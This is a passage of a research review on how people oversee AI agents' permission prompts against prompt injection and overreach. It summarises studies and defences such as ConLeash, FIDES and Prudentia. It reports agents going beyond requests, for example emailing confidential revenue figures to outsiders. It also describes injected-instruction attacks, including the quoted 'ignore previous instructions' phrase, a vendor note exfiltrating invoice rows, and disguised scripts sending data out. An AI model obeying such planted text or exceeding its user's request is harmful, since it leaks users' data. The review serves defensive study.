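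Three of the four categories mixed necessary actions with overreach, and the invoice task has the same problem. The agent has to send something to the auditor, so a rule against sending information would stop the job. A rule allowing it would let the agent send the raw rows too, and "ask me first" would bring back the prompt about report.csv. Yan suggests narrower rules based on the recipient, amount, purpose or type of data. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study of software practitioners, recommends keeping what an agent may do separate from what the user asked for. Its participants also cared whether they could undo an action. A single rule about deletion misses that distinction, since the deletion category in Yan's script covered both moving a promotional email to the trash and permanently deleting a work record.

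Software also has to recognise which rule applies. In the user study, Yan had assigned every action to its category by hand. A separate test used a language model to sort 120 tools into categories using their names, descriptions and input formats. With a simulated "never" rule for each type of action, the model's sorting let through 14% of the tools the rule should have blocked and wrongly blocked 4% of the others. The test used tools with ordinary descriptions and did not cover misleading ones, which an attacker who controls a tool can write.

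### Permissions with a boundary

ConLeash, a permission system that appeared in May 2026, has users choose a rule after the agent makes its first concrete request. When an agent asks to read a file, for example, the user can allow access to that file, its folder or a larger part of the project. Later requests within that boundary run without a prompt, and any request outside it prompts the user again. The software compares requests by where the data comes from, where it goes, how sensitive it is and whether the agent will read, change, delete or run something. Users can also write plain-language prohibitions that later approvals cannot override.

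Its developers tested ConLeash with 16 people, most of whom used AI assistants at least daily. In a screening survey, three said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 said they had chosen "Always Allow" just to make prompts stop. Each participant did three tasks with ConLeash and three with ordinary prompts, where "Always Allow" covered everything a tool could do. In four of the six tasks, a recorded agent went beyond the request. For instance, an agent asked to send a client a project update also emailed confidential revenue figures to two outsiders.

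Participants chose a lasting permission in 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash and 13.3% with ordinary prompts. Fifteen of the 16 preferred ConLeash, and the other had no preference. In Yan's experiment, people decided in advance with only 18.6% of their rules. The two studies differ too much for a direct comparison, but people may find it easier to decide about a concrete file or recipient than about every future case of "sending information".

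The developers also measured how often the software missed a request that exceeded an earlier permission:

| Test | Requests beyond a permission or prohibition | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted sessions, beyond an earlier permission | 1,440 | 0 |
| Scripted sessions, against a user's prohibition | 356 | 15 (4.2%) |
| Real sessions from six software developers, beyond an earlier permission | 291 | 13 (4.5%) |

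The perfect score is little evidence of how the system would perform elsewhere, because a language model wrote the scripted sessions and the developers derived the correct answers by simulating the system's own decision procedure. The real sessions are a better test, although the developers again labeled them using their own definition of a boundary. On the same sessions, Claude Code's automatic mode stopped only six of the 291 requests. That mode checks for commands that are dangerous in themselves and doesn't track what the user has allowed before, so the comparison mainly shows that the two systems do different jobs.

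These figures describe how often ConLeash brings a request to the user's attention. The user study reports which kinds of permission people chose, but not how often they denied requests that went too far. The denial rate matters because, in Yan's results, automated review flagged every case of overreach and people still approved nearly half.

An attacker could also exploit the user's initial decision about the boundary. If an injected instruction triggers the first request to contact a new address and the user grants lasting permission, later messages to that address will also go through. In the invoice task, ConLeash could mark the raw rows as sensitive and track them into report.csv. But it treats anything made from sensitive data as sensitive, so it would also mark a file containing only the permitted totals.

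## How rare attacks and frequent prompts affect approval decisions

Half of the requests that Hossain and colleagues showed participants were malicious, and more than a third of the actions in Yan's experiment were overreach. People supervising a real agent, however, may approve hundreds of harmless actions before seeing a harmful one. When attacks are rare, most denials stop legitimate work, and people tend to miss a larger share of the attacks.

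### 409,000 decisions in a browser game

*Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) reports results from a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands under time pressure. Many commands are routine, such as running a project's tests, but about 34% are threats, such as opening the file that holds the user's cloud credentials. The results cover more than 40,000 runs and 409,000 decisions.

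Players missed about one threat in three. Every threat was caught by 35.2% of players, but only 20.8% did this while blocking at most a fifth of the safe commands, and 7% approved everything. An average run contained only three or four threats, so some players probably got perfect scores by luck. Someone with a two-in-three chance of catching each threat would catch three in a row about 30% of the time.

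| Type of threat | Example | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious destruction | Deleting everything on the disk | 11.7% |
| Lasting change to the system | Planting a job that runs on a schedule | 23.8% |
| Sending data out or running outside code | Installing a package with a name that imitates a well-known one | 33.4% |
| Going beyond the task | Opening a file of cloud credentials | 35.0% |

Players most often missed the command "npm run analyze", approving it 64.7% of the time. It runs whatever script the project's settings file lists under the name "analyze". In the game, a log just above the prompt displayed that script, which sent data to an outside server. Players missed this command and two similarly disguised ones 52.5% of the time, compared with 28.4% for the other attempts to send data out or run outside code. Users of Hossain and colleagues' chronological log also had the evidence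 on the screen, but they had no deadline and took a median of 38.6 seconds per decision.

Players also blocked a lot of legitimate work. They refused 45% of requests to clear out a folder of old build files and 59% of requests to switch to an internal source for packages. They approved opening the command line's settings file 45.9% of the time, but the right answer there depends on the user, because opening the file is harmless unless the developer keeps passwords in it.

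These are one blogger's figures from people who chose to play, and the 40,000 runs may come from far fewer people. Time pressure probably raised the miss rate, while knowing that threats were coming probably lowered it, so the one-in-three miss rate is a poor estimate of what people miss at work. The differences between commands are more informative, since players faced all of them under the same conditions.

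### One useful denial in 190

Users of the consent ledger denied 75.8% of unsafe actions and 14.2% of benign ones. If half of all actions were malicious, 84% of the denials by a reviewer with these rates would stop an attack.

Now suppose that one action in 1,000 is malicious. Out of a million actions, 1,000 are malicious and she denies 758 of them. She also denies 141,858 of the 999,000 benign actions. Only 758 of her 142,616 denials, or about one in 190, stop an attack.

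In general, let *m* be the share of actions that are malicious, *H* the share of malicious actions she denies, and *F* the share of benign actions she denies. The share of her denials that stop an attack is

*mH* / (*mH* + (1 − *m*)*F*).

When *m* is small, this is close to *m* × *H*/*F*. So if attacks become ten times rarer, the share of her denials that are useful falls about tenfold, even though her judgement is as good as before.

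Careful review also takes time. Users of the ledger took a median of 33.2 seconds per decision. At that pace, the reviewer would need more than nine hours to review 1,000 actions, which on average would include one attack.

### How common injected instructions are on the web

The real rate depends on what an agent reads and who wants to attack its user. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) provide an estimate for public web pages in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 crawl for 3,963 phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", then checked whether each match was addressed to an AI system. They confirmed 12,075 injected instructions on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. An agent that read 1,000 randomly chosen pages a day would encounter one of these pages about once every four months.

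The sites' own operators had added about 81% of these instructions, and many were not attacks on users. The most common template told AI systems to return random numbers, and another told them they had no permission to use the page. When Khodayari and colleagues tried the instructions on 13 models, compliance was highest, at 8%, for smaller models that received the page as plain text. About 70% of the instructions were in parts of the page that browsers don't display, so a user watching the screen could not have seen them.

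The search would have missed instructions in ordinary wording, such as the email about restructuring materials that OpenAI describes. It also did not cover private inboxes or files, where a targeted attack is more likely to arrive. If an attacker targets a company's finance staff, those employees can face frequent attacks even though attacks remain rare for everyone else.

For most users, though, malicious actions are probably much rarer than one in 1,000. If the rate were one in 100,000, the reviewer in the example would deny about 19,000 actions for each attack she stopped.

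### Why people miss more when targets are rare

So far, the example assumes that the reviewer catches 75.8% of attacks however rare they are. Experiments on visual search suggest that she would catch a smaller share when attacks are rare. In these experiments, people looking for a target, such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag, miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Researchers call this the low-prevalence effect.

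*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites a simulated baggage-screening task in which the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. Targets are rarer than 1% in real cancer and airport screening, according to Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies in which trained radiologists and airport screeners also missed more targets when targets were rare.

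An email experiment is closer to an agent user's situation. Sawyer and Hancock (2018), in *Hacking The Human*, gave participants 300 emails, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate. Accuracy followed a logarithmic curve, so lowering the attack rate from 2% to 1% would reduce accuracy about as much as lowering it from 20% to 10%. At the 1% rate, each person saw only three attacks, so individual scores are unreliable.

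Sawyer and Hancock call their result a "prevalence paradox", because automated defences that remove most attacks also make people more likely to miss the ones that get through. People supervising AI agents could likewise become more likely to miss attacks as developers make the agents harder to hijack.

People miss more targets when targets are rare, in large part because they require more evidence before reporting one. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes people looking at fewer objects in each image, deciding faster that nothing is there, and raising fewer false alarms, but also finding fewer targets. People also sometimes give the usual answer out of motor habit, which could easily happen with a prompt where the answer is nearly always "allow".

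The table shows what happens when the reviewer in the example changes her criterion. Her ability to tell malicious actions from benign ones stays at the ledger users' level (*d′* = 1.77), and one action in 1,000 is malicious.

| Benign actions denied | Malicious actions denied | Denials per attack stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 14.2% | 75.8% | 188 |
| 3% | 46% | 67 |
| 0.1% | 9% | 12 |

To deny fewer harmless requests, she has to let more attacks through. That could be sensible if interruptions cause significant problems and the likely damage from an attack is small. The estimate in the last row is especially rough because it applies the bell-curve model far outside the range of the original data.

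The low-prevalence effect is also hard to counter. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a study that tried seven remedies, including forcing people to respond more slowly and having two people search together. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they also increased false alarms.

None of these experiments involved approval prompts, and reading a command differs from scanning an image. An experiment that varied only the share of malicious prompts would show how large the effect is for people supervising agents.

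### Habituation and one dangerous prompt

Habituation means that people respond less to a warning or prompt after seeing it many times. It depends on how many prompts a person has seen, while the low-prevalence effect depends on how few of them matter. An agent that keeps asking for approval of harmless commands can cause both.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test in which 1,053 paid testers did coding work in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

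Habituation would produce this decline, but tiredness could too. Anthropic does not explain how the swap was timed or how many testers had seen 50 prompts by then. If those testers reached 50 because they clicked quickly, they may have been less careful from the start.

The testers also had little to lose because the code was not their own. Anthropic does not report how often they refused harmless commands. The company published the study to support replacing most approval prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The blogger Willison (2026) accepts that people tire of approving actions, but wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about stopping prompt injection.

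Players of the browser game caught about two thirds of threats, far more than the testers did. The players expected threats and saw them often, whereas each tester saw one without warning. The two groups also differed in who took part and which commands they saw, so rarity alone may not explain the gap. Knowing what to look for matters too, as it did in Braz and colleagues' code-review experiment.

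### What a 97% approval rate can show

Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its August 2026 article. In the later article, Anthropic suggests that many users approve by reflex, noting that they reject 3% of prompts but 39% of Claude's proposed plans.

When attacks are rare, careful and careless reviewers can both approve nearly every request, so a high approval rate does not by itself show carelessness. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of requests and someone who never looks approves 100%. Comparing approval rates for commands and plans does not settle whether users are careless either, because a user can reject a safe plan if she prefers another approach but is less likely to have a preference about a routine command.

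OpenAI's automated reviewer for its coding agent, Codex, also approves nearly every request it reviews. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of 10,000 actions from the company's internal use. Of these, 9,280 ran inside a restricted environment where Codex needed no approval. The other 720 would have interrupted a user, and the reviewer approved 713 of them (99%). In a separate test on artificial prompt injection cases, it denied 99.3% of attempts to run remote code, steal secrets or upload data, and 90.2% when the test included other kinds of harm. These are the developer's own figures, but they show that a reviewer can approve almost every ordinary request and still stop most attacks.

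Users' settings are clearer evidence that many requests get no review. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission prompts bypassed, and that 62% of users have at some point bypassed prompts or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, covering an earlier Anthropic study, reports that new users automatically approve everything in about 20% of sessions and that experienced users give the agent more freedom. Greater trust, more ambitious tasks or fatigue could each explain these choices.

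Anthropic also compared outcomes in sessions that its safety system had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. A language model graded the sessions. The comparison was not randomised, so differences in the users or their work may explain some of the gap.

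### What developers say, and what went wrong

In an October 2026 survey of 107 software practitioners reported in *Let the Agent Do It?*, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved by default. When asked about changes over time, 33.6% said they had become less careful, though the researchers think this figure is probably an underestimate. One interviewee said that careful review defeated the purpose of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

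Most respondents (76.6%) said they checked more carefully when an agent asked to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% did so when a request was unexpected. Almost all (98.1%) were more willing to grant read-only access. An attacker could exploit this willingness, because stealing a password starts with reading it. Most respondents (61.7%) said they would never let an agent access sensitive data, but they can refuse such a request only if they recognise it. In the browser game, players missed 35.0% of the threats in the category that included opening credential files.

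*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, dated February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, and the rest described demonstrated attacks or weaknesses. Failures of user review contributed to the problems described in 105 reports. In 80 of those, the agent's actions were approved automatically, and in 31 the approval prompt did not give the user enough information. At least six reports involved both.

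Even a careful reader may not be able to tell from an approval prompt what a command will do. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code is in that file to run. In one test, a user asked Codex to replace a single word in a file, and the prompt showed a dense shell script for doing it.

The 290 reports don't measure how often human review fails, because few people file a report when they catch a mistake in time. Most involved ordinary errors or weak safeguards, and prompt injection contributed to only 21. The 80 cases of automatic approval aren't evidence of how well people read approval prompts, because no prompt was shown.

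Zhong and colleagues also recorded when users discovered the damage, where this was known. Users noticed immediately in 83% of these cases, noticed later in 10%, and remained unaware in 8%. The unnoticed cases typically involved silent theft of credentials, and they are public only because security researchers reported them. Victims can't report a theft they never notice, so the true share of unnoticed cases is probably higher.

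## Designing oversight around what people can detect

A better display or a better-timed prompt may help people notice evidence of an attack when it is on the screen. If there is no evidence, or none that a user could be expected to understand, only a limit enforced by software can stop the attack. Support for these approaches comes mostly from studies of ordinary agent errors and from software tests without human participants.

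### A display that raised confidence but not detection

Many agents give their users a trace, which is a record of the agent's plan, actions and explanations, often with screenshots. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied how well people find errors using the trace from Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web under a user's supervision. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company, and none involved an attack.

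In the first study, people ran several tasks at once and could step in at any time. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none reached the right answer. Another participant, who was ordering pizza, read in the log that the agent had added three items to the cart and believed it, although the agent had added only two.

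The researchers then compared three ways of summarising a finished task: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text linked to screenshots, and a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognised that it was wrong in 39% of cases with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the checklist. Each type of summary was tested on different tasks, which could explain some of the gap.

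People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable, and a compromised agent's process can look reasonable too. In the invoice task, a flowchart might show the agent selecting rows, writing a file and sending it to the auditor, which is roughly what the user asked for.

In the final study, the researchers added the checklist to the full trace and linked each requirement to highlighted evidence. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the ordinary trace and four with the new display. Half the answers were wrong. The counts in this table are the whole numbers that fit the paper's percentages and averages.

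| | Ordinary trace | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) |
| Wrong answers detected | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time to detect a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer (1 to 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |

The new display didn't help people detect more wrong answers. The two extra correct judgements were about right answers, which people using the ordinary trace rejected twice. People detected errors about 41 seconds faster with the new display, but the 95% confidence interval includes zero. The increase in confidence about wrong answers is only just distinguishable from chance (standardised effect 0.85, interval 0.01 to 1.88).

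If that increase is real, it matters for safety. With the ordinary trace, people were less sure of the wrong answers they accepted than of the right ones. With the new display, they were about equally sure of both, so they had less reason to recheck the wrong ones.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the checklist's green ticks contributed to the false confidence. They had prepared the checklist by hand from the agent's account of its work, so a requirement got a tick even if the agent wrongly claimed to have met it. A compromised agent could get ticks in the same way. To be useful against an attack, the checklist would have to draw on records that the agent can't alter.

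*From Watching to Steering* (2026) reports better results for VibeTrace, a display for coding agents. Participants answered multiple-choice questions about ten recorded sessions, and the paper concludes that they understood the sessions better and faster with VibeTrace than with the coding tool's own log. But some questions were about where an error was or what caused it, which told participants that an error existed, a hint that users rarely get when their agent has been hijacked.

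### When to ask for confirmation

The timing of a check affects how much a user has to review at once. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) began with observations of eight people supervising agents such as Manus and ChatGPT Agent. They mostly checked the work only at the end, and seven disliked this. When a result looked wrong, they usually went back through the record to find the first bad step, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while it redid the rest.

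The researchers built a model that places checks where they minimise the expected time for the whole task. A check takes a few seconds, but it can save the time spent finding an old mistake and redoing the steps after it. Suppose a shopping task has eight steps of 20 seconds each, and the agent gets each step right 87.5% of the time, as in the study. The chance of an error in the first four steps is 1 − 0.875^4, or about 41%. A check halfway could save the agent from redoing the last four steps, which take 80 seconds. The average saving is about 33 seconds (0.41 × 80), not counting the time saved on finding the mistake.

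In a test of the model, 48 people supervised a simulated agent in shopping, image editing and a cooking game. Checks placed by the model reduced the average time per task from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds (13.5%) compared with a single check at the end, and 39 of the 48 participants preferred them. The time fell by about 29% when the error came early, hardly changed when it came in the middle, and rose by 4.5% when it came late. Each confirmation also took 38% less time, because people had fewer steps to consider.

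Shorter stretches between checks might also help people detect injected instructions, since there is less history to piece together. But the model would be a poor guide for placing checks because it accounts only for time. If the agent got 99.9% of steps right, the halfway check in the example would save about a third of a second on average, so the model would exclude it. A rare attack on a reliable agent could therefore go unchecked, no matter how much damage it did.

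The model also assumes that if a step is confirmed as correct, every earlier step was correct too. That may be reasonable for a shopping cart, where the current contents show whether the earlier steps worked. But a hijacked agent could send a file to a stranger in step three and still display the correct cart in step four. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding money and risk to the model's costs, and requiring a check before high-stakes actions however accurate the agent seems. They have not tested either change.

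### Limits that work whether or not anyone notices

Restricted permissions and sandboxes are the simplest limits. A sandbox is an environment that controls which files and connections a program can use. If the agent's sandbox has no network access, a README instruction to upload a private file fails even if nobody reads the README. But the invoice agent needs the invoice rows and a connection to the auditor, so its limit has to depend on what data it sends.

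Information-flow control makes this possible. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), a group at Microsoft describes FIDES, a system that labels every piece of data an agent handles. One label records whether the source is trusted, and another can record who may read the data. Anything the agent derives from several pieces is untrusted if any piece was untrusted, and only people who may read every piece may read the result. Before any action with real consequences, conventional software checks the labels against a policy, so the decision doesn't depend on the language model's judgement.

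*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy for tools that send data. The agent may send something if it decided to do so before untrusted data reached it, or if every recipient is allowed to read what it is sending. In the invoice task, the agent has read the vendor's untrusted note, and the auditor is not allowed to read the raw rows. The software therefore stops the agent from sending report.csv, without having to recognise the injected instruction.

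As with ConLeash, a file containing only the permitted totals would inherit the label of the raw rows, so someone would have to approve its transfer or write a more precise policy.

FIDES reduces this problem by keeping untrusted text away from the model that plans the work. The planning model receives a placeholder, and a separate model with no tools can read the text and return an answer in a fixed format. This works well if the plan doesn't depend on the text's contents. But an agent told to complete everything on a to-do list has to read the list, and once the planning model does so, the policy restricts what the agent can do next. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) recommends making it impossible for untrusted input to trigger consequential actions, even though this means an agent can't do arbitrary tasks.

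*Conflux* (Buckley and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) proposes using the permissions an organisation has already given people. An action can go ahead only if everyone whose input influenced it is allowed to take it. A vendor isn't allowed to send the company's accounts to anyone, so the rule blocks the transfer once the vendor's note has influenced it. The rule would also block an honest transfer of totals if the note had influenced it.

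Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argued informally that any defence will block some honest requests or let some attacks through. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt prove a version of this for defences that see only the text, since an authorised colleague and an attacker could write identical documents. Their rule avoids the problem only if the system accurately records everyone who influenced the model, and they make no claim about how much useful work it would allow.

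### What the limits cost

With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo, but this kind of protection can also keep agents from completing ordinary tasks. Kolluri and colleagues report that earlier systems of this kind reduced task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) reports that an agent running on GPT-4o completed 83.7% of ordinary tasks with AgentDojo's built-in defence alone, 62.5% under a policy based on where data came from, and 33.2% under the policy from FIDES. The test used AgentDojo's standard agent, which presumably lacked the placeholders that help FIDES complete more tasks.

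Rules about individual tools may interfere less with ordinary tasks. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) cites an evaluation of Progent, a system that enforces such rules, in which attack success on AgentDojo fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, while the completion rate for ordinary tasks fell only from 79.4% to 76.3%.

Progent did much worse in *INFUSE*, which adapted it to agents that work through a command line. There was no clear reduction in attack success, and task completion fell by 64% to 75% on three of the four models measured. *INFUSE* cautions that the result applies only to its adaptation. One likely reason for the difference is that a rule about an email tool has a clear meaning, whereas a single command-line tool can do almost anything.

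These limits also don't stop every attack. FIDES treats tool descriptions as trusted, so it would not stop the HAT-Lab attack that inflated a competitor's fare. Controls on actions don't ensure that an agent's answer is true, so an injected instruction could still make it leave an urgent message out of a summary. They also don't prevent ordinary mistakes, such as misunderstanding the request. People still have to check for all of these problems.

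### Fewer approvals, and who answers them

Kolluri and colleagues argue that completion rates hide a benefit of information-flow control, which is that users have to approve fewer actions. They compared four versions of an agent on AgentDojo, including their own system, Prudentia, which plans its work to avoid breaking the policy. These are the results with OpenAI's o3-mini:

| When the agent needs approval | Approvals in completed tasks | Tasks completed without any approval |
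|---|---|---|
| For every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Only when labels break the policy | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| The same, with untrusted text hidden (FIDES) | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| The same, with planning around the policy (Prudentia) | about 17 | 59.1% |

They argue that people should make fewer decisions because frequent prompts cause habituation, which does not affect policy checks. The researchers report that no attack succeeded, but no people took part. They assumed that a person would stop every malicious action that reached a prompt, which is the weakest premise in their argument. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, reviewers approved about a quarter of malicious requests even with the consent ledger.

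Fewer prompts don't guarantee more careful answers. In Yan's experiment, the people who set standing rules saw fewer prompts but approved more overreach. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites a broadly similar finding from a comparison of ways to oversee computer-use agents. The choice of method affected how many problematic actions users encountered more than it affected their ability to correct them.

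Prudentia can also prompt the user to endorse a whole document as trustworthy. If an email lists ten jobs, the user makes one decision instead of ten. But if the email also contains an injected instruction, endorsing the email by mistake removes the protection from everything the agent does with it. To avoid that mistake, the user has to find the instruction in the text, which none of the README readers did, although nobody had asked them to look for one. Attackers can also influence the text of an approval prompt, so Kolluri and colleagues suggest showing users the data's labels and origin, which an attacker can't change.

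### What to expect of the person

Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that current agents make their users worse at oversight. Developers can't test every sequence of steps in advance, so someone has to supervise the agent while it runs. This takes attention, an understanding of what the agent is doing, and skill in the task. People lose these when a machine does most of the work, a problem Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983 as an irony of automation. As a system improves, its operator gets less practice for the rare cases when it fails.

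They add that training could make the problem worse. If developers count approvals as a sign of success, quick approvals by tired users could train agents to write confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim.

Their remedies include changes to both products and workplaces:

- Users record their own decision before seeing the agent's recommendation.
- The agent presents related actions together, and software checks whatever doesn't need human judgement.
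- Employers plant known errors in the agent's work to see whether reviewers catch them.
- Reviewers take breaks, rotate between tasks, regularly work without AI, and don't personally benefit from approving the output.

Planting errors for reviewers to find is the measure most clearly relevant to prompt injection. Reviewers would see problems more often, much as searchers do during bursts of frequent targets in visual search, and employers could measure the detection rate. The case for making people stop and think is weaker. In the AI Watchdog experiment, requiring people to answer a warning in writing worked no better than letting them dismiss it. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that users may dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance, and that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance.

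They also answer the objection that better explanations would solve the problem, arguing that explanations can be wrong and that users may accept them as a starting point instead of thinking for themselves. The false confidence that came with the green ticks is consistent with this argument.

The weakest premise in Mitchell and colleagues' argument is that using agents causes people to lose the ability to oversee them. Much of the evidence they cite comes from other uses of AI, such as essay writing, or from developers' accounts of their own work. None of the experiments with injected instructions followed people for long enough to measure a decline. The README readers missed the instructions without using an agent at all, and HAT-Lab's participants missed most attacks within a single session, so many people may never have had the ability in the first place. Breaks and practice also can't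 help someone notice an attack when the prompt shows only a request to send report.csv.

OpenAI advises users to review each confirmation carefully, which makes the user a final check. The argument for this is that automated defences miss some attacks, and the user knows best what she asked for and what she is willing to share. The check depends on the confirmation showing something that would look wrong to her and on her reading it closely enough to notice, and the approval experiments give reason to doubt both.

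These positions overlap. Mitchell and colleagues also want to save people's attention for decisions that need it, and information-flow control is one way to do that. The disagreement is about the decisions that remain. Removing the others may be enough if people can make the remaining ones well. Otherwise, people need training, time and evidence, or the system has to block more actions without asking.

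### What products ask for and what the law requires

OpenAI uses technical safeguards as well as user oversight. Its 2026 account of agent security compares an agent to a customer service worker whom some customers will try to deceive. A company limits the refunds such a worker can give so that a successful lie does little damage, and OpenAI recommends designing agents on the same principle. Its check on data leaving ChatGPT also covers the pages its Atlas browser opens and the searches its research agent runs. Apps inside ChatGPT run in a sandbox that detects unexpected communication and asks the user for consent.

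OpenAI also advises people to stay logged out in Atlas when a task doesn't need an account, and to give specific instructions instead of telling an agent to take "whatever action is needed". Staying logged out protects the user even if she doesn't notice an injected instruction, because an agent with no access to her bank account can't make a transfer from it.

Other products have different rules for which actions need approval. GitHub Copilot Chat in Visual Studio Code runs read-only actions automatically and asks the user to approve the rest, according to Kolluri and colleagues. Anthropic has gone further in Claude Code, where an automated check has replaced most approval prompts by default since August 2026.

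Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise the Act, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the output, intervene, override or disregard the system, and stay alert to automation bias. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that the duties for high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system.

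Many everyday agents would fall outside Article 14 because they are not high-risk systems. The invoice agent is probably one of them, but an agent that chooses between job candidates, as in one HAT-Lab task, would probably be covered. For covered systems, telling overseers about automation bias is unlikely to be enough, since Parasuraman and Manzey found that neither training nor instructions reliably prevent it. The requirement that people can interpret the output may help more if regulators take it to mean that a reviewer must be able to see where the data came from.
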